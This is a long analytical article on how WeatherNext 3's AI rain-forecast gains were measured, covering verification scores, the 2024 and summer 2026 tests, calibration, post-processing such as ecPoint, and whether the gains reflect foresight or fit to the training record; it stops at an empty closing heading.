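The score penalizes a dry forecast on a day of heavy rain about five times as much as a forecast of heavy rain on a dry day. It is "equitable", meaning that always forecasting the same category gives an average penalty of 1 over the long run, whichever category it is. A forecaster in a desert therefore can't get a good score by predicting dry weather every day, as they could if the score were the share of forecasts that were correct.

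SEEPS uses only three categories, so once both the forecast and the measured amount count as heavy, the score is the same whether 20 or 200 mm fell. It also scores single forecasts rather than probabilities. Ben-Bouallègue and colleagues describe the diagonal score, which applies the same penalties to ensembles.

### The fractions skill score: allowing for small displacements

The fractions skill score, introduced by the meteorologists Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean in 2008, softens the double penalty for storms forecast slightly out of place. Testers choose a threshold, such as 5 mm, and a window several boxes wide. They calculate the fraction of boxes above the threshold in every window, for the forecast (f) and for the observations (o), and then:

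FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² ÷ Σ(f² + o²)

The score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), a study of AI rain forecasts for Switzerland, describes the denominator as the worst case, with no overlap between forecast and observed rain. If a storm fills one box in a long row and the forecast places it one box too far east, the score is 0 with a one-box window, 0.67 with a three-box window, and 0.80 with a five-box window.

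One drawback of this tolerance is that forecasting too much rain can raise the Fractions Skill Score, as Antonio (2026) shows mathematically. In one case, a forecast unrelated to the observed pattern scores 0.50 if it has the right amount of rain above the threshold, and 0.58 if it has 1.7 times as much. Antonio therefore recommends relative thresholds, which compare, for instance, the wettest 5% of boxes in the forecast with the wettest 5% in the observations. The score still favours somewhat blurred forecasts, though less than a related score that Antonio examined.

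*Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) measures the displacement itself, as the distance the forecast rain would have to move to match the observed rain. Rasp and colleagues chose neither SEEPS nor any of these location scores for WeatherNext 3's rain, although pooled CRPS also allows for displacements within a patch.

### Why ECMWF uses several headline scores

ECMWF publishes both single forecasts and ensembles, which need different scores. Rodwell explains that the Brier score and similar probability scores are a poor fit for single forecasts because they unduly reward a forecaster who always predicts the category that contains the median amount. Where most days are dry, that means forecasting dry weather every day. ECMWF therefore uses SEEPS for its single rain forecast and a skill score based on CRPS for its ensemble. It adopted SEEPS partly because the score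 varies little with the sample of days, which makes slow progress visible. By this measure, its rain forecasts gained about two days of lead time between 1993 and 2011. Forecasts for the tropics remained about four days behind those for the rest of the world.

The diagonal score is a third headline measure for rain. Haiden and colleagues write that it puts more weight on telling different outcomes apart, while the CRPS measure responds more to calibration. After ECMWF upgraded its model in November 2024, the ensemble's rain forecasts improved on the diagonal score but not on the CRPS measure.

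Such disagreements are normal because a forecast can improve in one respect and stay the same or get worse in another. So Rasp and colleagues write in the WeatherNext 3 paper that there is no agreed best score for rain. Even a perfect set of scores would not measure how people use a forecast. JWGFVR gives the example of a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. It would do poorly on most standard scores, but a forecaster writing a public warning for that region could find it very useful. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season would score almost perfectly but be useful to very few people.

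## The measured gains, by reference record, baseline and lead time

Google has published two tests of WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts, both in the technical paper by Rasp and colleagues. The larger test covers all of 2024 and is the source of the CRPS reductions of up to 60%, 30% and 10%. The smaller one covers six weeks in the summer of 2026, uses forecasts from the systems' operational data feeds, and adds a stronger baseline, ECMWF's AI-based ensemble AIFS ENS.

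### Set-up of the two tests

| | 2024 test | Summer 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Period | all of 2024 | 1 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Forecast starts for CRPS | 00 and 12 UTC | 00 and 12 UTC |
| End of WeatherNext 3's training data | end of 2023 | 30 June 2026 |
| ENS | 10 km grid, 48 members | 25 km grid |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25 km grid | 25 km grid |
| AIFS ENS v2 | not included | 25 km grid |
| Totals scored against IMERG | six hours | none |
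| Totals scored against MRMS | six hours | six hours |
| Totals scored against rain gauges | 24 hours | six and 24 hours |

Forecasts started twice a day and ran for up to 15 days, with 732 starting times in 2024 and 84 in the summer test. For 2024, the researchers used versions of WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext 2 whose training data ended in 2023, so neither model had been trained on that year's weather.

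WeatherNext 3's two satellite-based rain outputs are hourly, and a six-hour total is the sum of six hourly values. None of the comparisons with other models use the hourly values, although many people look at hourly rain charts in weather apps. The paper's only scores for hourly rain compare WeatherNext 3 updated every hour with WeatherNext 3 updated every six hours. A comparison with AIFS ENS would have needed forecasts from a newly released add-on model that fills in its hourly steps, and those were not yet readily available.

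The researchers scored the 48 ENS members with fair CRPS and left out the control run. They noticed that one of their two sources of ENS forecasts stores the data at reduced resolution, which slightly raised ENS's error for some variables, including temperature and wind. The rain forecasts came entirely from the other source, so they were not affected.

In the 2024 test, ENS and WeatherNext 3 both had rain forecasts on a grid of about 10 km, so a finer grid cannot explain the gain over ENS. It may explain part of the gain over WeatherNext 2, whose 25 km forecasts the researchers interpolated to match each reference record. For temperature, pressure and other surface variables, they repeated the comparison at points that both grids share, and WeatherNext 3 was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. They do not report this check for rain.

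ECMWF upgraded the forecasting model behind ENS in November 2024 and again in May 2026, so the 2024 test mostly compares WeatherNext 3 with a version of ENS that is now two upgrades old.

### CRPS in 2024

| Reference record | Total | Largest reduction in CRPS | Output head with the lower CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | six hours | 60% | IMERG |
| MRMS | six hours | 30% | PARDIG |
| Rain gauges | 24 hours | 10% | about equal |

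Rasp and colleagues give the three percentages in a passage about the PARDIG head, then add that the IMERG head had even lower errors against IMERG. The 60% therefore seems to belong to the PARDIG head, whose output is only indirectly linked to the record used for scoring.

The order reverses on MRMS, where the PARDIG head did better than the IMERG head. This comparison is more informative because neither head was trained on MRMS. For developers choosing between the two outputs, the published scores for the United States favour PARDIG, which Google still labels "experimental". A developer whose system was built around IMERG might reasonably choose the IMERG output.

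The paper also reports errors at weather stations for other variables. At short lead times, the error for temperature near the ground was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. For wind, the reduction was about 5%. The 10% reduction for rain at gauges lies between those results. Google trained a separate output on station temperatures but did not train any part of the network directly on wind or rain measured at stations.

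The three maximums all occur at "early lead times", which the text does not define. The gain on later days is therefore uncertain, but from a day ahead onwards, the error was at most 10% below that of the baselines at rain gauges and at most 30% below on MRMS. Rasp and colleagues plot the scores against lead time but list no values for the second, fifth or tenth day.

WeatherNext 3's percentage gain is likely to decline somewhat at longer lead times even if its advantage in millimetres stays the same, because every system's errors grow with lead time and the same advantage is a smaller share of a larger error.

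Comparisons at the shortest lead times also unduly favor WeatherNext 3. A physics-based model needs some hours to bring its starting state into balance with its own equations, a process called spin-up, and its rain forecasts are less accurate during that time. Rasp and colleagues suspect that spin-up causes the pronounced lack of spread in ENS's rain forecasts at six hours. WeatherNext 3 also benefits from satellite images taken after the nominal start of the forecast. If the largest gain fell at six hours, it would reflect both effects and would apply to a forecast that arrives too late to use.

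For some variables, WeatherNext 3 did not beat WeatherNext 2 at a lead time of six hours. Rasp and colleagues note that this has little practical effect, and the same argument applies to any gain in rain forecast accuracy at that lead time.

### Gains by amount of rain

The Brier scores show for which amounts of rain the forecasts improved. Rasp and colleagues calculated them for six-hour totals of at least 0.2, 1 and 4 mm, against all three reference records. For the main comparison with WeatherNext 2, they used forecasts from all four main runs of the day. For the rain gauges, they used six-hour totals instead of the 24-hour totals used for CRPS.

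Both satellite-based outputs of WeatherNext 3 beat WeatherNext 2 and ENS at all three thresholds, on all three records and at every lead time. This is the clearest published evidence that the improvement lasts beyond the first day, but it does not show how large the improvement is.

WeatherNext 3 improved most at predicting whether a place would get any rain, and less at predicting whether it would get a moderate amount. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate may care more about the moderate amounts, since 0.2 mm of rain barely wets the soil.

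Google's announcement illustrates the improvement with maps of the probability of more than 1 mm of precipitation. WeatherNext 2's map has broad, diffuse areas of likely rain, while WeatherNext 3's has narrow bands close to those in the satellite record. The maps show the kind of change the scores reflect, but they cover a single forecast chosen by Google, so they add little evidence about how often that change happens.

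Scores are harder to interpret at higher amounts. Suppose 3% of six-hour periods bring 4 mm or more. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 3% would get a Brier score of 0.029, and no forecast two weeks ahead is likely to do much better. Two models may differ only in the third or fourth decimal place, and a few storms could decide which scores better. Rasp and colleagues give a similar caution about higher amounts at longer lead times and call for more specific measures. The highest threshold tested, 4 mm in six hours, is still ordinary rain, well below the downpours that cause floods.

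On the threshold scores, the IMERG head again did best against IMERG, and the PARDIG head did best against both MRMS and the gauges. On CRPS for 24-hour totals, however, the two heads were about equal at the gauges. The PARDIG head's advantage is thus consistent against radar but less certain at gauges, where it depends on the score and perhaps on the length of the total. The threshold comparison does not include the third rain output, which imitates ECMWF's own rain.

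### Calibration against IMERG

Rasp and colleagues used reliability diagrams to compare the calibration of the PARDIG head with that of WeatherNext 2 and ENS. The diagrams covered one event, 1 mm of rain in six hours, and used one reference record, IMERG.

WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated than the two baselines, which were both overconfident, and its calibration stayed stable through all 15 days of the forecast. ENS was at its worst at six hours, the lead time affected by spin-up.

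IMERG is a weak choice for judging calibration, because WeatherNext 3 was trained on it and the baselines were not. The overconfidence of ENS about rain is probably real, since WeatherBench 2, Google's earlier benchmark, also found it using ERA5 as the reference record, and ERA5 has far more light rain than IMERG. The size of that overconfidence may still depend on the record. WeatherNext 3's good calibration has not had a comparable second check, which diagrams based on MRMS or gauges would provide.

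A worldwide diagram can also hide errors that cancel. If forecasts of 60% came true 40% of the time in one region and 80% of the time in another of equal size, the point for 60% would lie exactly on the diagonal, even though users in both regions would get misleading probabilities. The published result is therefore stronger evidence that WeatherNext 3's probabilities are reliable as a global average than that they are reliable for a particular town.

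A forecast can stay well calibrated over 15 days while becoming less informative. With less evidence about more distant days, a well-calibrated forecast moves towards the usual frequency of rain for that place and season. An overconfident model keeps giving high and low probabilities that don't match how often it rains. For someone looking at the end of a two-week forecast, the gain may mostly be seeing "30%" where an older model would have given 60% one day and 5% the next.

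### The summer 2026 test

Between July and mid-August 2026, Rasp and colleagues compared the production version of WeatherNext 3 with three operational systems: WeatherNext 2, ENS and AIFS ENS version 2. ECMWF introduced AIFS ENS version 2 on 12 May 2026. It has a control member and 50 members that start from the slightly varied atmospheric states used in ENS.

At the gauges, the new version of AIFS ENS performed strongly against WeatherNext 2 and ENS, the two baselines of the 2024 test. WeatherNext 3 still had a substantial lead over the new AIFS ENS, and WeatherNext 3's two satellite-based outputs were roughly level. On MRMS, the PARDIG head had the lowest CRPS "by some margin", ahead of the IMERG head and the baselines.

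Rasp and colleagues give no percentages for these differences in the text. The order of the systems suggests, however, that the 2024 percentages may somewhat overstate WeatherNext 3's lead in late 2026, even if they were accurate for 2024. If AIFS ENS had become the best of the three competing systems at the gauges by 2026, a reduction measured against WeatherNext 2 or ENS overstates the lead over the best available alternative.

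The summer test has one advantage over the 2024 test, because all four systems were running as they do for users. NASA's Final version of IMERG was unavailable for those weeks because the agency was moving to version 08, so the summer test has no result to compare with the 60% result.

The test's main weakness is its short period. A single wet week over the central United States would make up a sixth of it, and MRMS covers only that country. The 84 starting times also provide less evidence than 84 independent ones would, because forecasts that begin 12 hours apart mostly predict the same weather systems. Rasp and colleagues describe the rain results as relatively noisy, especially on MRMS, and warn against reading much into small differences. They smoothed the six-hour curves with a 24-hour running average to make them easier to read.

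The result is also limited to July and August, when the United States gets many showers and thunderstorms, which are among the hardest kinds of rain to forecast. Success in those months is encouraging, but it may not carry over to winter storms or snow, where the satellite records behind WeatherNext 3 are weakest.

Two of the baselines were at a disadvantage. Rasp and colleagues took ENS from ECMWF's open data, which offers it only on a 25 km grid, although the system runs at about 9 km. WeatherNext 2 started from analyses made with ECMWF's new model version, which differed from anything in its training data. The paper says in one place that its training ended at the end of 2024 and in another at the end of 2025, but both dates come before the first data from the new version, in January 2026. WeatherNext 3 had trained on several months of data from the new version, and AIFS ENS on some. It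 is unclear how much this difference worsened WeatherNext 2's forecasts. These disadvantages make the comparison with AIFS ENS the most useful of the three, although AIFS ENS was also on a 25 km grid.

### Brightband's leaderboard and other outside tests

Google cited live tests from Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* as evidence of WeatherNext 3's overall lead. This public leaderboard ranks AI and physics-based weather models, scoring their live forecasts every day with standard measures and openly available software. Because the forecasts are issued before the weather happens, no developer can have trained or adjusted a model on the outcome.

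According to the aggregator NeuronFeed, Brightband is a San Francisco company building an AI forecasting system from raw weather observations. That makes it a potential competitor of Google, with no obvious reason to favour Google's model. The two have a small connection, since Rasp and colleagues thank Ryan Keisler, a member of Brightband's founding team, among many others in their paper. Such thanks are common in a small field and don't discredit the ranking.

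The ranking adds little support for the claims about rain, though. Neither Google's announcement nor its developer documentation gives a rain score from the ranking or specifies which variables it covers. A model could rank first overall because of its wind, temperature and pressure forecasts even if its rain forecasts were only average.

Google's statement also dates from the day of the release. The production model's training data run to 30 June 2026, so by 3 September live scores for that version could cover at most about nine weeks. A daily leaderboard can change as more weather comes in and competitors update their models, so a first place in September may not last.

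A second public leaderboard appeared in November. *Global Weather Model Leaderboard* (2026) describes a project by the AI developer VIDRAFT that has scored daily forecasts since the start of 2026. It covers 24 cities on six continents, one to seven days ahead, and includes daily rain totals. The listed models include ECMWF's physics-based and AI systems, systems from several national weather services, and VIDRAFT's own system, which combines forecasts from other models. The leaderboard does not include WeatherNext 3.

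VIDRAFT sensibly scores models only on the cases they have in common, because a model that happened to miss the difficult days would otherwise look better than it is. For rain, however, its leaderboard uses ERA5 as the reference record and root-mean-square error as the score, and both choices favour forecasts with too much drizzle. If WeatherNext 3 were added, its satellite-based outputs could score worse even where rain gauges would agree with them, so the result would be weak evidence about the accuracy of its rain forecasts.

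No weather service or university appears to have published its own evaluation of WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts by early December 2026. An outside team that began when the model was released three months earlier would have only one autumn of live forecasts to evaluate.

Google offers WeatherNext 3 forecasts for 2026 and is adding those for 2024 and 2025. With these, others could repeat the main test over a longer period and add regions, thresholds or records that Rasp and colleagues left out. The value of these forecasts depends on which version of the model produced them. Google trained the production model on data up to June 2026, so its "forecast" for a day in 2024 would cover weather in its training data, and its scores would look too good.

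Google can avoid this problem by using the versions of WeatherNext 3 that Rasp and colleagues describe, which have training data ending before 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 and July 2026. A fair archive would use the version with training data ending before 2024 for the 2024 forecasts, the next version for 2025, and so on. Google does not specify in its model overview whether the archive follows this rule, so an outside team would need to find out before drawing conclusions.

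Once NASA releases IMERG version 08 data for late 2026, researchers can score live forecasts against a global record that differs somewhat from the one used in training. A large gain on version 08 would be more convincing than the same gain on version 07, though the two versions will share most of their satellites and methods.

### Which results fit the 50% claim

Google's developer documentation reports a gain of up to 50% over physics-based forecasts on IMERG, which is still the figure that best matches Google's promise to the public. It is unclear why the documentation gives only 50%, since the largest CRPS reduction against ENS or WeatherNext 2 in the 2024 test is 60%, and ENS is the only physics-based system in that test.

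The 60% may be the gain over WeatherNext 2 and the 50% the gain over ENS. If both occurred at the same lead time, the errors could be, for example, 0.50 mm for WeatherNext 2, 0.40 mm for ENS and 0.20 mm for WeatherNext 3. WeatherNext 2's error for rain would then be 25% larger than that of ENS, which is possible given its coarser grid, but unusual. For surface variables in general, Rasp and colleagues found larger improvements over ENS than over WeatherNext 2.

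Alternatively, the documentation may leave out the earliest lead times. ENS has its spin-up problem at six hours, so the gain over it may reach 60% at that lead time and at most 50% later. The developer and public figures would then both describe forecasts from about a day ahead. This reading seems a little more natural because it also explains why Google attached "a day or more ahead" to the public figure, but neither the paper nor the documentation confirms it.

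A reduction as large as 50% most likely comes from the 0.2 or 1 mm threshold, because the Brier score improved most near the boundary between rain and no rain. On the reading that best fits the evidence, the public claim would mean that the error in WeatherNext 3's probability of light rain, measured against NASA's satellite estimate, is in the best case half that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

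No published gain against ground measurements is close to 50%, even at the favourable early lead times. Rasp and colleagues give no percentages for the summer test's rain results, so that test can't support a 50% figure either.

### The claim about regions with poor forecasts

Google promised that rain forecasts would improve most where they had been less reliable, but it gave no figures for this, and the text of the technical paper doesn't break down rain scores by region. The IMERG results are averaged over the whole globe and the gauge results over all stations.

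The gain was 60% worldwide, measured against IMERG, and 30% in the United States, a country with good forecasts, measured against MRMS. This difference is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, because the region and the reference record both change. The smaller gain could come from the place, from the use of radar instead of satellites, or from both. Scoring the same forecasts against IMERG over the United States alone, and then over Central Africa, would separate the two effects.

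There is good reason to believe the claim. ECMWF's rain forecasts have long been weaker in the tropics than elsewhere, and in Southeast Asia they predicted far more rain than gauges recorded. A model that avoids such errors can improve on existing forecasts more there than in a region where those forecasts are nearly unbiased.

Such a gain could easily have little effect on the gauge results, because so few gauges are in the tropics. In the gauge collection used to test PARDIG, the share is about 8%. If the share were the same here, and the error fell by 30% at tropical stations and by 8% everywhere else, from the same starting level, the average reduction would be just under 10%. A worldwide figure of 10% is therefore compatible with either a large improvement in the tropics or none.

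Percentage gains could also mislead readers about where forecasts improved most. In a dry region, where much of the baseline's error may consist of false drizzle, removing the drizzle might cut the error from 0.04 to 0.02 mm, a gain of 50%. In a monsoon region, a fall from 2 to 1.6 mm would be a gain of only 20%, but 20 times as large in millimetres and probably far more useful to people there. Judging Google's regional claim would require each region's scores in millimetres as well as the percentage gains, preferably checked against local rain gauges.

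## Better foresight or better calibration: where the gains come from

WeatherNext 3 reduces CRPS by up to 60% on IMERG, 30% on MRMS and 10% at rain gauges. All three figures come from the same year of forecasts, so better foresight about storms cannot easily explain why they differ so much. A forecast can also score better because its amounts and probabilities fit the record more closely, even if it predicts where rain will fall no better than before.

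Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, split CRPS into parts that separate these two kinds of improvement:

CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that uses only the past climate. Miscalibration is the part of the error that the best possible statistical correction of the forecast's amounts and probabilities would remove. Discrimination, which measures foresight, is the margin by which the corrected forecast beats the climate forecast.

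The Brier score splits the same way. The forecaster in the made-up year of rain forecasts scored 0.167, which is 0.039 for miscalibration, minus 0.077 for discrimination, plus 0.205 for uncertainty. Adjusting the probabilities to match how often it actually rained removes the 0.039 and leaves the discrimination unchanged. Google has not published a split like this for WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts, so the evidence on foresight is indirect.

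### Testing on a record used in training

WeatherNext 3 was trained to predict IMERG, while ENS and WeatherNext 2 were not. In an invented example of how much this can matter, eight of ten grid boxes stay dry and two get 5 mm of rain. The baseline forecasts 0.3 mm in each dry box and 4 mm in each wet one.

| Forecast | Error in the dry boxes | Error in the wet boxes | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
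| Baseline | 2.4 mm | 2.0 mm | 4.4 mm |
| Baseline without the drizzle | 0 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Baseline with 5 mm in the wet boxes | 2.4 mm | 0 mm | 2.4 mm |

The baseline already had the rain in the right two boxes, but removing the drizzle still cuts the error by 55%. Correcting the rain amounts in those two boxes while keeping the drizzle cuts it by only 45%.

The result also depends on which precipitation record the forecast is scored against. Suppose a second record shows 0.2 mm in each of the eight boxes that are dry in the first. The baseline's total error is then 2.8 mm and the drizzle-free forecast's is 3.6 mm, so removing the drizzle increases the error by 29%. A network trained on a record learns how much light rain that record contains, and that amount varies widely between records.

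*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the earlier version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast rain of less than 1 mm far too often. The developers bounded the network's output values, which largely corrected the problem. The revised version had better SEEPS scores against weather station observations at all lead times, but it improved only marginally on a score that compares hits with false alarms. The developers had also changed the training schedule and added data, so the bounds may not account for the whole SEEPS gain.

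WeatherNext 3's own outputs show the effect of the training record most directly. The IMERG and PARDIG heads share almost the whole network, so they work from the same predicted storms. Yet the IMERG head scores better on IMERG, and the PARDIG head scores better on MRMS. This reversal must come mostly from what each head learned about the record it was trained on.

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for other variables. They compared a version of GraphCast built on ERA5 with one adapted to ECMWF's operational analysis. The ERA5 version did better when ERA5 was the reference record, most clearly for temperature one day ahead.

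The PARDIG head also beat the baselines on MRMS and at the gauges, which none of the models had trained on, so imitation of IMERG can't explain all of the gains. But those results don't prove better foresight. Shalev and colleagues found that PARDIG agreed with ground radar much better than ECMWF's rain did. A model that predicted exactly the same storms as WeatherNext 2 would therefore probably still score better on MRMS if it had learned from PARDIG how to estimate their rainfall.

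Two other results suggest that WeatherNext 3 does more than remove drizzle. Its Brier score also improved at the threshold of 4 mm or more, where changing forecasts of 0.3 mm to zero has no effect. It also kept its lead over ENS on IMERG when Rasp and colleagues averaged the rain over larger areas. A model that only removed drizzle could easily lose on area averages. In the ten-box example, removing the drizzle lowers the baseline's average from 1.04 mm to 0.8 mm, which is further from the true average of 1 mm. Neither result rules out other kinds of calibration, though, such as correcting overconfidence or a tendency to forecast too much rain overall.

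Removing a bias is useful in itself. People who see light rain forecast on every dry afternoon soon learn to ignore it, and may then ignore a correct forecast. But a simple correction to the old forecasts could have brought some of the same benefit, and many weather services already make such corrections.

### Raw forecasts and the forecasts people receive

Weather services call these corrections post-processing. Vannitsem and Demaeyer, of Belgium's weather service, date the practice to the 1960s, when forecasters first used linear regression on past forecasts and observations to adjust new forecasts. This method is called model output statistics. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, describe post-processing as a key part of forecasting at many national services.

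The usual extension for ensembles is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the members with a smooth probability distribution. EMOS uses past forecasts and measurements to estimate how the distribution's centre and width depend on the ensemble's mean, its spread and, for rain, the share of dry members.

Quantile mapping is a simpler method that replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount of the same rank. If a model forecasts rain on 60% of days and the gauge records it on 40%, quantile mapping turns the lightest third of the model's rainy days into dry ones. It would remove the drizzle in the ten-box example without any new information about the weather.

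ECMWF has its own method for rain, ecPoint, which Hewson and Pillosu described in 2021. It converts the average over a grid box into the range of totals that gauges inside the box might record. ECMWF's *Point Rainfall (from "ecPoint")* gives an example from Northern Ireland, where a box averaged about 17 mm in 12 hours while totals inside it ranged from about 2 to 60 mm. The method has three steps:

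1. It assigns each ensemble member's forecast for the box to a weather type, based on features such as the share of rain from showers and the wind speed aloft. The first operational version had 214 types.
2. For each type, a year of past forecasts and gauge readings shows how far gauges tend to differ from the forecast for the box.
3. It applies 100 of these differences to each of the 51 members, which gives 5,100 possible totals for a point in the box, and reduces them to 99 percentiles.

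In a year of global tests, raw ENS forecasts had too few dry cases compared with gauges, and ecPoint almost completely corrected this. ecPoint was also better than raw ENS at distinguishing cases with more than 50 mm of rain in 12 hours from the rest. By ROC area, a standard measure of this ability, ecPoint forecasts for day 10 were as good as raw forecasts for day 1 or 2. ENS has improved since then, but ECMWF reported in 2026 slides that ecPoint still improves rain forecasts in almost all situations after that year's model upgrade.

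Hemri, Hewson and colleagues (2022), in *How do ecPoint precipitation forecasts compare with postprocessed multi-model ensemble predictions*, tested ecPoint at about 850 gauges in and around Switzerland. At long lead times and in heavy rain, ecPoint tended to beat EMOS forecasts that drew on a regional model with a 2 km grid, even though the ENS forecasts ecPoint uses then had an 18 km grid. The EMOS forecasts were trained on only 45 days of data at a time, which may have made them less accurate.

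Post-processing often improves the score more than it improves foresight. In *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017), the best methods lowered the CRPS of six-hour rain forecasts at 87 French stations, but the corrected forecasts were no better than the raw ones at distinguishing rainy periods from dry ones. ecPoint can improve foresight more because it also uses forecast wind and instability, which add information missing from the rain forecast. It still depends on ENS to put the rain in the right area, and it cannot turn a dry forecast into a wet one.

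The most extreme case comes from tropical Africa north of the equator. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) compares ECMWF's ensemble (ENS) with station measurements from the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014. The raw one-day forecasts overestimated the probability of rain and scored worse than a forecast based only on past years' rainfall. Post-processing corrected the probabilities and made the forecasts about as good as the one based on past rainfall. A new model could therefore have beaten raw ENS there by predicting the usual chance of rain every day. ENS has improved since then, but this is the kind of region where Google expects its largest gains.

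A corrected version of ENS would be harder to beat than the raw one, and much of the 60% gain on IMERG would probably disappear. That doesn't make the published comparison unfair, because Rasp and colleagues compared raw forecasts with raw forecasts, and a model that needs no separate correction saves its users work. They make a similar point about temperature, where training WeatherNext 3 on weather station data builds in corrections that services have long left to post-processing. But the raw comparison doesn't show how much better WeatherNext 3 is than the corrected forecasts that many services already issue.

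Correction might improve WeatherNext 3's forecasts as well. Google tells developers that they may need to correct biases if their work requires close agreement with ground measurements. A fair test therefore requires correcting all the forecasts in the same way before comparing them.

### Correcting every model in the same way

Gneiting and colleagues developed a score for such tests, the potential CRPS. They note that researchers usually compare AI models with raw physics-based forecasts, although weather services don't use those forecasts raw. Their method, isotonic distributional regression (IDR), replaces each forecast value with a probability distribution fitted to the measured outcomes. Its only constraint is that a higher forecast cannot lower the probability of large amounts.

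The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecast values. In the ten-box example, the baseline and the drizzle-free forecast rank the boxes in the same order, with the two wet boxes highest, so both get a perfect potential CRPS of zero and the 55% difference between them disappears.

Gneiting and colleagues applied this to 2020 forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind, but not rain. GraphCast still beat ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, so its lead on those three variables didn't depend on calibration alone.

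Nath and colleagues used isotonic distributional regression (IDR) to correct rain forecasts for Africa from ENS and three AI models: GraphCast, GenCast and FGN (the design behind WeatherNext 2). The reference records were IMERG and two other estimates that combine satellite and gauge data, RFEv2 and CHIRPS. They always fitted the correction on different years from the ones they tested it on. The AI models had not trained on these records, since they learned rain from ECMWF data.

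After the same correction was applied to each model, GraphCast and FGN beat ENS by a median of about 5%. Their lead varied by region and season. On IMERG data, it was about 3–5% in the Congo Basin, while around Cameroon and Gabon from June to September it exceeded 15% one day ahead and fell to 2–5% on later days. GraphCast, which produces a single blurred forecast, did almost as well as the FGN ensemble, although FGN's lead over ENS was statistically significant in more places at longer lead times. Much of the difference between raw scores can therefore come from calibration.

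The median lead stayed close to 5% on all three records, except on CHIRPS at seven and nine days in two of the three seasons. In millimetres, the AI models' lead in rainy areas was about twice as large on IMERG as on the other two records, but ENS's lead over a climate forecast was also about twice as large there. Google's percentages, by contrast, fall from 60% to 10%, which suggests that much of the fall comes from calibration to the record and from the special difficulty of gauges. The comparison is loose because RFEv2 and CHIRPS resemble IMERG more than ground radar or single gauges do.

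The 5% is a median of only the places where the difference from ENS was statistically significant, so the typical lead across all of Africa is probably smaller. Some test years overlapped with the AI models' training data, but the figures for the lead over ENS use only 2024 and 2025, which mostly did not. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funded the work but had no role in the design or analysis. One co-author works at ECMWF.

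These results allow a very rough estimate of how much of WeatherNext 3's gain comes from better foresight. FGN's calibrated lead over ENS was about 5%, and WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by about another 5% for winds, temperatures and humidity aloft, where both models learned from the same kind of data. If both figures carried over to rain worldwide, foresight would account for a lead of about 10% over ENS. That lead could be larger on the first day, when satellite images help most, and the improvement over WeatherNext 2 may not carry over to rain at all. But foresight would have to improve much more than this to explain most of a 60% gain.

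### Interpolation from coarser grids

Rasp and colleagues interpolated the 25 km forecast to score it on a finer record, which adds error for rain. If WeatherNext 2 forecasts 5 mm at one grid point and none at the next, linear interpolation gives 3 mm at 10 km from the first point and 1 mm at 20 km. Where the record has a sharp edge to the rain area, the interpolated forecast has a band of drizzle.

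Rasp and colleagues isolated this effect for other variables by scoring only the points that both grids share, but they did not do so for rain. The penalty for WeatherNext 2 was largest for temperature near the ground and sea-level pressure at early lead times. The same check would not work on IMERG, because its grid is offset by half a box from WeatherNext 3's, so the two share no points. Testers could instead average both forecasts and the IMERG record over boxes of 25 km or more.

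Interpolation cannot explain the 2024 lead over ENS, because ENS had a 10 km grid in that test. There is also some evidence that resolution matters less once forecasts are corrected. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022) compares ECMWF ensembles that mixed members with finer and coarser grids. After EMOS correction, the differences between the mixtures were no longer statistically significant for 24-hour rain totals in Europe. Differences in six-hour totals might be larger, since rain has less time to even out between neighbouring grid boxes.

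### Spin-up in the first hours

Spin-up weakens ENS's rain forecasts at a lead time of six hours, so it may inflate the largest published gain. But it can't account for WeatherNext 3's advantage on later days, and WeatherNext 3 had better Brier scores than ENS throughout the 15 days. Testers could remove the effect by leaving out the first day, which would also match Google's public claim about "a day or more ahead".

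AI models may have the same problem at every lead time. An analysis doesn't include rain, so for recent years WeatherNext 3's analysis-rain head was trained on rain from the first six hours of successive ECMWF forecasts, when spin-up errors are largest. It could repeat those errors throughout its own forecasts. WeatherNext 2 probably has this weakness too, since the only rain data it was trained on came from ECMWF. The satellite-based outputs avoid it, which would be a real improvement in calibration rather than in foresight.

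### What a 10% gain at the gauges can hide

Part of the forecast error at rain gauges comes from rainfall varying within a grid box, and no model can remove all of it. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the box stays dry, half gets 4 mm and a quarter gets 8 mm, a perfect forecast of the average has a mean error of 2 mm at a randomly placed gauge. A probability forecast that gives those three amounts their correct probabilities has a mean CRPS of 1.5 mm. Getting a lower CRPS would require knowing where in the box the gauge stands relative to the showers.

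Suppose a baseline forecast has an error of 2 mm, of which only 0.5 mm is avoidable. A new model that cuts the error by 10%, to 1.8 mm, removes 40% of the avoidable error, so the 10% figure may seriously understate the progress.

In the example, the fall from 2 to 1.5 mm is a 25% gain that comes entirely from describing the variation inside the box, as ecPoint does for ENS. WeatherNext 3 learned to forecast rain from maps with 10 km boxes and has no output trained on gauges. Its 10% lead over raw ENS is small enough that ecPoint might match or beat WeatherNext 3 at the gauges, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

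ecPoint covers 12-hour totals up to day 10, so testers would have to add up WeatherNext 3's hourly rain over the same periods. They could then treat the 99 percentiles as ensemble members, as Hemri and colleagues did.

Unavoidable error still affects a user at a single location. If 10% is the right figure for gauges, that user's forecasts are at best about 10% better by this measure, no matter how much of the avoidable error the model has removed.

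### Experiments that would separate the causes

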